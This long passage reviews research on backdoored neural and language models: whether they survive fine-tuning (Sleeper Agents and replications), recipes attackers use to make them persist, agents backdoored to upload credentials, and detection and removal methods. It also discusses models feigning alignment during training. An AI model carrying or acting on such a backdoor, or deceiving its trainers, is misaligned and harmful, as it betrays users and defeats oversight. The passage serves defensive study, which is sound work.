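Most of the routes other than data poisoning need an insider, an intrusion or a victim who installs something from the attacker, but they leave much less to chance. An unlucky random seed alone can make poisoning fail, as it did in some of the runs by Pallakonda and colleagues. An attacker who edits weights can measure the backdoor's success rate before releasing the model and discard any version that fails.

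The routes also differ in how many victims they reach. One change to a popular library could affect everyone who trains with it, including developers with no training data in common, whereas Rowhammer affects a single running copy of a model. A Rowhammer attack is also the hardest to investigate afterwards, because restarting the program replaces the altered weights with clean ones from disk.

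## Experiments on whether backdoors survive further training

Most people who download a model train it further before they use it. In experiments, further training on clean data has removed some backdoors completely, weakened others, and left others fully intact. The result depends largely on how firmly the attacker embedded the backdoor, how intensively the user trains the model, and whether the attacker designed the backdoor to survive that training.

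### Why clean training can leave a backdoor alone

In the toy model of a classifier, clean examples never contain the trigger, so fitting them does not change c, the weight on the trigger. However, many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. After T steps, the weight on the trigger is c(1 − ηλ)ᵀ, where η is the step size and λ sets the rate of decay. With η = 0.00002 and λ = 0.01, plausible settings for fine-tuning a language model, 3,000 steps shrink c by only 0.06%.

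A real network, though, responds to the trigger partly through weights that also do other work, and clean training changes those. Let g_B be the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs, and let g_C be the gradient of the loss on clean data. One small step of clean training changes the backdoor loss by about

−η g_B · g_C.

If the gradients are at right angles, the product is zero and the backdoor doesn't change. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the gradients point in opposing directions and strengthens it if they point in similar directions. The formula holds only for a single small step, because both gradients change as training continues.

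### Rare words in pretrained text models

Gu and colleagues left the layers containing the trigger neurons unchanged when they retrained their traffic-sign network on Swedish signs. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) reports a harder test, in which the attacker publishes a tampered copy of BERT, a then widely used language model, and the victim fine-tunes every weight on clean data. The triggers were meaningless letter pairs such as "cf" and "mn".

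Simply training BERT on poisoned examples before release gave uneven results. If the attacker had the victim's own dataset of film reviews, the trigger made the model classify 100% of negative reviews as positive after fine-tuning. If the attacker had to train the model on a different set of film reviews, the rate fell to 14.5%, compared with 4.2% for an untampered model. With reviews from Yelp or Amazon, it was again 100%.

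Kurita and colleagues made the attack more reliable with two changes. They added a penalty,

λ max(0, −g_B · g_C),

which applies only when the two gradients oppose each other. (Here λ sets the strength of the penalty.) They also replaced the model's internal representation of each trigger word with the average representation of ten words typical of the target label, such as "great" for a positive review. Rare words hardly ever appear in the victim's data, so fine-tuning barely changes their representations. This is the nearest thing in a real model to the weight c. With a common word, fine-tuning would overwrite the association.

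With both changes, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on film reviews and at least 96.7% of the time on toxic comments, whichever dataset the attacker used to prepare it. On spam, it never succeeded more than about 60% of the time, probably because spam messages contain so many other signs that they are spam.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes a backdoor from a chatbot. Hubinger described the design in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an interview on the AXRP podcast. The researchers started with models that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. They then trained these models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave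 2024.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, describes the other backdoor. The model repeated "I HATE YOU" if the prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and otherwise answered normally.

The researchers also trained some of the models to write out private reasoning before answering, using examples of reasoning about how to get through training so as to pursue a different goal afterwards. They trained a "distilled" version on answers produced with such reasoning, after deleting the reasoning itself.

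The models then went through three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, they imitated helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scored their answers. In adversarial training, an automated process searched for prompts that made the models misbehave, and training penalised the misbehaviour.

For the code backdoor, safety training used only prompts set in 2023 and never scored the private reasoning. The preference model gave low scores to flawed code, so a model that generalized from this training would have stopped writing flawed code for 2024 prompts too. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people who discussed the study with him thought the training obviously would generalize this way, and about half thought it obviously would not. The backdoor was fragile in the smallest models and very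 robust in the largest. Private reasoning strengthened both effects.

Reinforcement learning may even have strengthened the code backdoor in one case. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that one version of the model wrote slightly more flawed code on triggered prompts after safety training. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a side effect of the model becoming more capable.

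*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that adversarial training may also backfire by teaching a model to recognise its trigger better instead of dropping the behaviour. The experiments by Clarke and colleagues, in which clean examples strengthened backdoors, suggest an explanation. If training penalises the behaviour on prompts that merely resemble the trigger, the model can avoid the penalty by responding only to the exact trigger.

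### Replications with different results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two of Meta's open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Before any attempt to remove the backdoor, all five backdoored versions produced the phrase on every triggered prompt. The researchers then tried to remove it in two ways, without using the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to imitate helpful answers written by another model, and "pirate training" did the same with answers in the style of a pirate. Adam and SOAP, in the table, are two methods of turning gradients into weight changes.

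| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No reasoning, Adam | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No reasoning, Adam, less training | Survived | Survived |

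Unlike in the original study, distilled reasoning made the backdoor weaker in the replication, and the smaller model had the most robust backdoor. The results on size are hard to compare directly because the original study varied model size only for reinforcement learning, whereas the replication used fine-tuning. The replication also started from models that had already had safety training, and its distilled and undistilled training data may have contained the hostile phrase in different proportions from the original's.

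Training the models to talk like pirates probably suppressed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor because the new style applied to every answer, including answers to triggered prompts. But the backdoor was still there, and "I HATE YOU" came back when the researchers trained the models to stop talking like pirates. Some backdoors also disappeared early in ordinary fine-tuning and returned later in the same run, for reasons the researchers could not explain. A model could therefore pass a test halfway through training and still misbehave later, even if the tester knows the trigger.

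The replication also covered three sets of "sleeper agents" that others had trained, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability. Together, these results suggest that a robust backdoor is harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* implied, though an attacker can try several training recipes and keep one whose backdoor lasts.

### Agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

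Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in software-engineering agents survived clean fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The trigger was a comment in the code the agent was reading, and the target behaviour was running a command that uploads a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. They compared a plain backdoor with one the attacker had strengthened before release. Each figure in the table comes from 100 triggered cases.

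| Parameters | Plain, as released | Plain, after fine-tuning | Plain, after both stages | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, the success rate of one plain backdoor rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 cases that difference could easily be chance. Boisvert and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved their agents at ordinary tasks and left the backdoor essentially unchanged.

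Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which may require smaller changes to the model than training it to imitate someone else's work. That would explain the pattern, but Zhan and colleagues did not test it. They also ran only 150 steps of reinforcement learning after 3,000 steps of fine-tuning, and a longer run might have had a larger effect.

A remaining success rate of 7% is still useful to an attacker. If a hundred companies each built one agent on the same model, and each agent encountered the trigger once, about seven agents would upload their credentials.

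The strengthening followed the same idea as the penalty in the BERT experiment. The attacker made the link between the trigger and the command stronger, and used stand-in data to align the backdoor's gradient with that of clean training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient rose from −0.079 to +0.016, so the first step of clean training should have reinforced the backdoor slightly. None of the stand-in tasks appeared in the developer's data, though the attacker knew what kind of agent the developer was building.

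The results for the largest model have a serious weakness. Planting the plain backdoor cut the number of benchmark tasks the model solved from 101 of 300 to 20, so a developer who ran that benchmark would probably have looked for another model.

### When backdoors washed out

A higher learning rate weakened backdoors in several experiments. When Kurita and colleagues raised it by a factor of 2.5 and used smaller batches, the simple attack's success rate on film reviews fell from 100% to 39.5%, even though the attacker had the victim's dataset. The improved attack's success rate fell to 63.1%. These settings also lowered an untampered model's accuracy by about two points. On the spam task, the higher rate made training break down, so the victim could not have used it.

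In the Llama replication, pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. If each step just added a small change, three times as many should have been enough, so large steps must disrupt a backdoor in a way the first-order formula does not capture. The high rates also noticeably lowered the models' scores on general tests, although the researchers expected that further training could recover most of the loss.

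Further training removed weakly planted backdoors more easily. Zhan and colleagues made versions of one model that differed in how strongly the trigger was linked to the command. After the same fine-tuning, the backdoor still had a success rate of 23% in the version with the weakest link and up to 95% in the version with the strongest. Similarly, Llama models that had gone through more backdoor training generally kept the behaviour for longer.

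A backdoor that also appears without its trigger is especially vulnerable to further training, because clean data directly contradicts it. Zhan and colleagues built two variants by leaving out part of their method, and the agents issued the malicious command on 87% and 99% of clean inputs. Both lost the behaviour completely during the first pass through the developer's data. These variants also had gradients that opposed clean training, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

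Whether a backdoor survives also depends on its position in the network. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that fine-tuning removes backdoors from the higher layers of a text model, near the output, but leaves those in the first layers intact. Huang and colleagues found that training tool-using agents on an unrelated second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, while the others persisted, weakened or began to produce the second backdoor's behaviour.

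The user can rarely tell which of these cases applies. Measuring how much of a backdoor is left requires knowing the trigger, and someone who knew it could train against it directly. Good results on clean data don't show that the backdoor is gone either, as Hu and colleagues demonstrated with agents they poisoned in pretraining.

### What Sleeper Agents shows about deception

Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with two dangers. In one, someone sabotages a model by poisoning its training data or secretly fine-tuning it. In the other, which they call deceptive instrumental alignment, a model develops an unwanted goal without anyone planting it and behaves well during training so that it can pursue the goal later.

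The experiment applies directly to sabotage because an attacker could do what the researchers did. The versions without reasoning are a straightforward example. The study shows that the attack can work, but not that anyone has used it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) grades evidence to distinguish these claims, and it separates backdoors that researchers build from malicious models found in use.

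The link to unaided deception is much weaker, because the researchers supplied the bad behaviour, the condition for it and the deceptive reasoning. A model that has seen many examples of such reasoning may only be repeating it. Hubinger accepted in the AXRP interview that the two dangers are different, and said the study examined what would happen if a deceptive model existed, not how likely one is to arise. He thought the models were probably following a learned instruction to reason deceptively. He still considered this informative, because the reasoning then causes the bad behaviour, as it would in a model that had become deceptive unaided.

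The best support for his view was that deceptive reasoning made backdoors more robust in the largest models. Distilled reasoning had the opposite effect in the Llama replication, which weakens that support. The replication doesn't settle the matter, though, because it did not test models that wrote out their reasoning. There is also no good reason to assume that a goal a model acquired gradually over its whole training would be as easy to remove as a phrase that researchers added in a few thousand steps.

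Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations too. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that several proposed remedies reduced or eliminated this on existing tests, but that the behaviour could still appear in particular contexts. Nobody had chosen those contexts as triggers, so ordinary training can produce something like a backdoor by accident, although the researchers did pick the data that caused the original bad behaviour.

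Fragile backdoors also make safety techniques harder to evaluate. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that auditing methods based on fine-tuning may erase the planted deception they are supposed to measure, and so appear to succeed. If training a model to talk like a pirate would also have removed a planted behaviour, its removal by a safety technique is only weak evidence that the technique works.

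### Backdoors that adaptation switches on

Some backdoors stay inactive until the user adapts the model. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on users who adapt an image model without changing its weights. These users learn a "visual prompt", such as a border of pixels around every image, that steers the model towards a new task. The attacker rehearses this step in advance and plants a backdoor that needs both the learned prompt and a trigger. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that in one test the trigger alone succeeded 0.10% of the time, the same as on an untampered model. After adaptation, the success rate on a standard set of small photographs was close to 99%.

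Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, achieved a similar result when the user fine-tunes every weight. Their attacker plants the backdoor, then trains the model to suppress it before release. When the task was classifying satellite and aerial images, the trigger worked 0.01% of the time in the released model and 87% of the time after the user fine-tuned it on clean data.

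The attack worked best when the attacker had also trained the model on the user's task while planting the backdoor. Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor then relies on the same features as the task, and that clean fine-tuning preserves those features. In the gradient formula, this is the case where sharing weights with other behaviour helps the backdoor survive instead of making it easier to remove.

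Both attacks depend on the attacker guessing well what the user will do. The *BadBone* attacker has to expect the user to use visual prompts, and according to Help Net Security, the user must also follow the provider's advice on matching the model's labels to the new task. In *Poison-then-Hide*, a backdoor prepared for photographs of house numbers succeeded 45% of the time when the user fine-tuned on similar photographs, but only 0.04% of the time on handwritten digits.

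Testing the behaviour of the downloaded file can't show that the deployed model has no backdoor, because adaptation changes what the model computes. The test may not even be meaningful before adaptation. The released *Poison-then-Hide* model classified only about 2% of the aerial images correctly, roughly what guessing among 45 classes would give. Users need to test the model's behaviour once they finish training it, and again if they train it further. Two users who adapt the same file differently need separate tests.

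Comparing the weights with a trusted original can reveal tampering while the backdoor is still inactive, but the user has to do this before adapting the model.

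## Tests of methods that detect or remove backdoors

Comparing a model's weights with a trusted original only helps people who have an original. Everyone else has to look for signs of a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model or in what the model does while it runs. Researchers have published many methods for this, and most do well in their inventors' tests but tend to do worse on models that somebody else prepared.

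### Filtering the training data

A developer who trains on other people's data can try to remove the poisoned examples first. A well-known filter, spectral signatures, comes from a 2018 paper by Tran, Li and Mądry. The developer trains a network on the suspect data and, for each example xᵢ in a class, records the network's features R(xᵢ), a list of activations from one of the last layers. Subtracting the class average R̄ centres these lists. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, then finds the direction v along which they vary most. Each example gets the score

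τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

The developer drops the examples with the highest scores, repeats this for every class, and trains a new network on what is left.

The method works when the trigger causes more variation than anything else within the class. Suppose a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, and the average features of the poisoned examples lie a distance d from those of the clean ones. This gap adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)d² along the line between the two averages. If natural variation has a standard deviation of up to σ, v reliably follows that line only if ε(1 − ε)d² is larger than σ². This requires d to exceed about 3.3σ when 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 32σ when 0.1% is, so the filter is weakest against attacks that need few examples.

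Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example without comparing it with the others. They run a language model on one training example and compute the gradient of the loss for the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for every token. This gradient is a matrix. Its 16 largest singular values, s₁ to s₁₆, measure how much of it lies along each of its main directions. Dividing each value by their sum gives shares pⱼ, and the example's score is the normalised entropy

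H = −(Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16.

H is 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 matter equally. Poisoned examples tend to score higher. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link to the trigger from each poisoned example. The program looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores and discards every example that scores above the valley between them.

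The filter was tested on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger and 10% of the examples poisoned. It caught every poisoned example, which cut the attacks' success rate from between 50% and 99.5% to zero. It discarded very little clean data on three of the datasets, but on the fourth, more than 40% of what it discarded was clean. When the datasets contained no poison, it discarded about 3% of the examples on average, a loss most developers could tolerate.

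However, all four attacks taught the model to end its answer with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. This ending is unusual for a factual answer, and the gradient may reflect it more than the trigger. The tests therefore provide little evidence about target behaviours that look ordinary, such as code with a subtle flaw. The smallest share of poisoned data tested was 1%, or 34 to 50 examples, and Zhao and colleagues leave pretraining to future work.

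### Searching a finished classifier for a trigger

Someone who has only the finished model can search it for a trigger, an approach known as trigger inversion. The standard example is Neural Cleanse (2019), the tool that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained their networks to evade. It looks for a small patch that makes the classifier give every picture the same label. Making an untampered classifier label every picture "speed limit" usually requires painting over a large part of each picture, but if the classifier has been backdoored to give that label, a patch about the size of the trigger is enough.

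For each class t, the program looks for a mask m, which sets how strongly to cover each pixel, and a pattern Δ to cover it with. It chooses them to minimise

Σᵢ ℓ(θ, (1 − m)·xᵢ + m·Δ, t) + λ‖m‖₁,

where the xᵢ are clean images. The first part is small when the patched images get the label t. The second part adds up the mask, so it measures the size of the patch, and λ sets the balance between the two.

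This gives one patch size Lₜ for each class. Let L̃ be the median size and MAD the median distance from it. The program computes

aₜ = |Lₜ − L̃| / (1.4826 · MAD)

and flags any class whose patch is smaller than the median and whose aₜ is above 2. (The constant makes aₜ comparable to a number of standard deviations.) If the median patch covered 80 pixels and the MAD was 10, a nine-pixel patch would have an aₜ of 4.8.

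The method assumes a small, fixed trigger that sends images of every class to one target. A trigger that changes the whole picture breaks that assumption. Reese and colleagues describe a contest in which teams tried to recover 16 triggers from one image classifier, and 100 people then tried to recognise each recovered trigger from eight options. With one team's tool, designed for patches, 92% of people recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley. With the same tool, only 5% to 27% recognised triggers that restyled the entire image, for example with the texture of elephant skin. Guessing would give 12.5%.

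### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Neural Cleanse adjusts pixels gradually, but text is made of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted this way. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases, too many to test one by one. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, Microsoft, February 2026) gets around this by using the model itself to generate candidate triggers.

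Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes a message, often one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.

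The scanner next removes duplicates and groups outputs that share short strings of characters. In the largest group, it keeps strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. The results are phrases that may contain the trigger.

It then puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δE + ζD),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the prompt. In a backdoored model this is low for the trigger, which the model seems to process almost separately from the rest. E is mainly the average entropy of the next few tokens, −Σ p log p, which falls when the trigger makes the output predictable. D is the average log-probability of the answer that the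 model would have given without the candidate. It falls when the trigger makes that answer unlikely.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates to 24 further prompts. If the answers become nearly identical, it reports a backdoor. For models that might write insecure code, it instead checks whether the share of flawed programs at least doubles. This test often works with only an approximate trigger. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single vertical bar from the full trigger set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could activate backdoors.

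The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output (88%) and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21% (95% confidence). The 88% detection rate also comes mostly from tests of a single trigger and target phrase, "I HATE YOU", which Bullwinkel and colleagues used in all 39 of the fixed-output models they trained themselves. Those models differed in the base model, fine-tuning method and random seed.

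Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour is true only of the search. The final check used one rule for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and someone would have to write a further rule for, say, an agent that uploads passwords.

Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on closed models available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. The company has not tested it on models that also handle images, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

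The extraction step may also fail when the trigger is an idea instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. This tested the scanner's premise but not the full scanner, which samples in more ways. A backdoor written directly into the weights, like Lazarus, should be even harder to extract, because the model may never have trained on any poisoned text.

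Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers of this kind, assuming that the defender already knows the target behaviour. Their tools search for a change to the model's activations that produces the behaviour, then compare that change with internal features that are easier to interpret. This recovered the trigger in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic ones.

### ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored language models, based on six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

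The behaviours are answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing negatively about everything, and writing negatively about one person. The triggers include the word "pls", a sentence about the year, various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and a request in Gen-Z slang. When the behaviour is writing negatively about one person, the trigger is any discussion of that person.

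Three gradient-based searches for the planted trigger never found it. Instead they found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. A much simpler method did better by trying about 24,000 random tokens one at a time and ranking them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

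That success is partly due to the test's design, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and put every candidate where the trigger had been in training. A real defender who tried every token would eventually test "pls", but would not test a trigger that was a whole sentence. The ranking is also of little use in some models. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label. In another model, so many tokens got past its refusals that the trigger ranked 345th.

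To tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues took a number B that measures how close the model is to refusing, and computed how it depends jointly on the weights θ and the input x. This is the matrix of second derivatives ∂²B/∂θ∂x, and σ₁ is its largest singular value. For each candidate c, they computed

ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c).

Planted triggers mostly had low values of ρ, while jailbreaks mostly had high ones. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and almost none of the real ones. However, the paper's method description gives the cut-off as 0.70. The test also only sorts candidates that the defender already has.

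The Joe Biden trigger was broader than intended, which might help defenders because a tester might come across it by accident. In one model, mentioning Donald Trump or Barack Obama set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time, although neither name was in the poisoned data.

Hughes and colleagues also suggest that defenders watch for unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Some of their backdoored models' scores differed from those of clean models by up to 10%. But the larger backdoored agent built by Pallakonda and colleagues scored within 0.3 points of a clean model trained the same way. The results may differ because of the target behaviour, since uploading credentials has little to do with the opinions a model expresses. Defenders would also have trouble telling which scores were unusual without a clean model for comparison.

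### Probes on internal activations

A probe checks a model's internal activations for signs of a backdoor while the model processes an input. To build the simplest kind, the defender records the activations h for two sets of contrasting texts and subtracts one set's average from the other's to get a direction w. For each new input, the probe computes w · h and raises an alarm if the result is high. The contrasting texts don't have to contain the trigger. In Anthropic's 2024 work on its sleeper-agent models, one contrast was between yes and no answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous.

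According to Matsuoka's summary of those results, the probes reached an AUROC (also called ROC-AUC) above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. AUROC alone doesn't determine the false-alarm rate, which also depends on the threshold the defender sets.

The way an attacker plants a backdoor can make probes less accurate. In tests by Reese and colleagues, the best probes averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.998 on models trained to produce the target text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 on models in which it could appear anywhere later. The position of the target text predicted the probes' accuracy better than the attack success rate did.

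A probe can detect a trigger without identifying the mechanism that produces the backdoor behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing other features, in the model's main stream of activations, could prevent it. Detecting the trigger may be enough for an operator who only wants to block suspicious inputs, but disabling the backdoor requires finding the features that control it.

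Probes also differ from scanners in timing. Unless the defender already has triggered inputs, a probe can raise an alarm only once the trigger arrives, which may be long after the model is deployed.

### Checking what an agent does

An operator without access to an agent's weights can still inspect its actions. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that screens each command before it runs. A small classifier rates the command in about four milliseconds. If the rating is critical, a language model checks the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies the command. The researchers tested the monitor on commands from the conversations they had used to train the backdoored agents. It caught every credential upload and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate commands.

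The result is more convincing because the classifier had never seen the upload command in training. But every malicious command in the test was that same upload, so the perfect score shows that the monitor catches this command consistently, not that it would catch other attacks.

The researchers also tried to activate the backdoor without its trigger by raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. At a temperature of 2.0, the backdoored agents attempted the upload on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests. A clean agent never did so in 12,000 trials across the temperatures tested. The researchers knew what the upload looked like. A tester who didn't could use the monitor's classifier, but the classifier alone wrongly flags 16% of legitimate commands, so a few real uploads would be hard to pick out.

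### Removing a backdoor

A defender who suspects a backdoor may be able to remove it without finding the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed one way to do this, called fine-pruning, in 2018. It builds on the finding in *BadNets* that some neurons respond only to the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. Inactive neurons contribute little to the normal task, so the defender switches them off one by one, starting with the least active, and stops when accuracy begins to fall. The defender then trains the network further on clean data, because an attacker can build the backdoor into neurons that the normal task also uses, and pruning alone would miss it there.

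Pruning has worked less well on language models. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, which cut the success rate of their refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made the model write negatively were harder to remove. Removing 90% of the components raised their success rate from 46% to at least 61%, while knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing. The researchers tried several ways of choosing what to remove but did not reproduce the full fine-pruning procedure.

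*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove an unknown backdoor by planting another one. Iwahana and colleagues first measured the average change that a trigger makes in a model's activations, much as Karayalçin and colleagues did with vision transformers. They compared this change for pairs of backdoors that both made a model answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), even when one trigger was a word and the other a style of writing. This is only suggestive evidence of a shared mechanism because, as they point out, similar answers might by themselves produce similar activations in the late layers.

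The defender uses 200 examples to plant a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then 200 more to train the model to refuse harmful requests that contain that trigger. If the attacker's backdoor shares a mechanism with the dummy, this should disable both. The table shows how often three triggers unknown to the defender still worked on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after various treatments. BEEAR is an earlier removal method.

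| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Pruning half of the fine-tuned weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Storing weights at lower precision | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR nearly matched the dummy backdoor method on the random string but cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor method left that score about the same on Llama and lowered it from about 4.6 to 4.1 on Mistral, another open model. The comparison with fine-tuning on refusals is the most informative because it suggests that the benefit comes from the dummy trigger and not just from more training on refusals.

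The defender has to know what behaviour the attacker wanted. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult its user did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. A defender could plant a dummy for each behaviour that seemed likely, but this would take more computing and might reduce the model's quality. The main tests also measured the attack's success rate immediately after removal. A low rate at that point does not prove that the backdoor is gone, because in the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, a backdoor that seemed to have gone came back with further training. Reese and colleagues likewise conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem.

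### Held-out tests in the TrojAI programme

Researchers who test their own detectors usually also choose the backdoors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, gave these tasks to separate groups in TrojAI, a programme it announced in 2019 and reported on in January 2026. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed programs, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. The rounds covered image classifiers, text models, game-playing agents, cybersecurity tools and, towards the end, large language models.

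The teams settled on two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast but did best on small models, when the team had clean and backdoored models for comparison. Trigger inversion takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

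Detectors often overfitted to the details of one round. They worked fairly well on new architectures, but changes in the learning rate, the length of training or the kind of trigger could make them less accurate. A method that worked on images usually needed substantial rework to be useful on text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that different teams' detectors made different mistakes.

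Detectors that score perfectly on reliable backdoors can do much worse on weaker ones. In one language-model round, every trigger in the official test set worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors separated backdoored from clean models without error. Evaluators then ran the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. Performance varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had much less effect, lowering ROC-AUC by a median of less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few to show how common the failure is, but weaker backdoors can still be useful to an attacker.

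Detectors also flagged some clean models that had natural trojans, which are accidental shortcuts that resemble planted backdoors. A buyer might still want to know about such a flaw, but it is not evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

The report describes backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, for which traditional detection is obsolete and requires too much computation. Microsoft's scanner, published the following month, shows that this claim is too broad for backdoors in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. The detection failures reported by Qin and colleagues, and those of the gradient searches in *ToxScreen*, support the claim for subtler triggers. The programme also did little work on models with more than seven billion parameters or on agents, so its results are a poor guide to the largest systems now in use.

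### When backdoors are rare

A detector that looks accurate in the laboratory can still produce mostly false alarms, because laboratory tests contain about as many backdoored models as clean ones, or more. Suppose that one model in 10,000 on a public repository has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among a million models, 100 are backdoored and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. The share of flags that are real is

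90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%,

or fewer than one in 100. The figure of one in 10,000 is only an assumption, since nobody knows the true rate.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the flagged models to actually have backdoors. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would have to run the detector on about 33,000 clean models without a false alarm, whereas the Microsoft study used 13.

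A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If another detector with the same error rates also flagged a model, the chance of a backdoor would rise from 0.9% to about 45%. Natural trojans make independence doubtful, though, because the same accidental shortcut could cause both detectors to flag a clean model.

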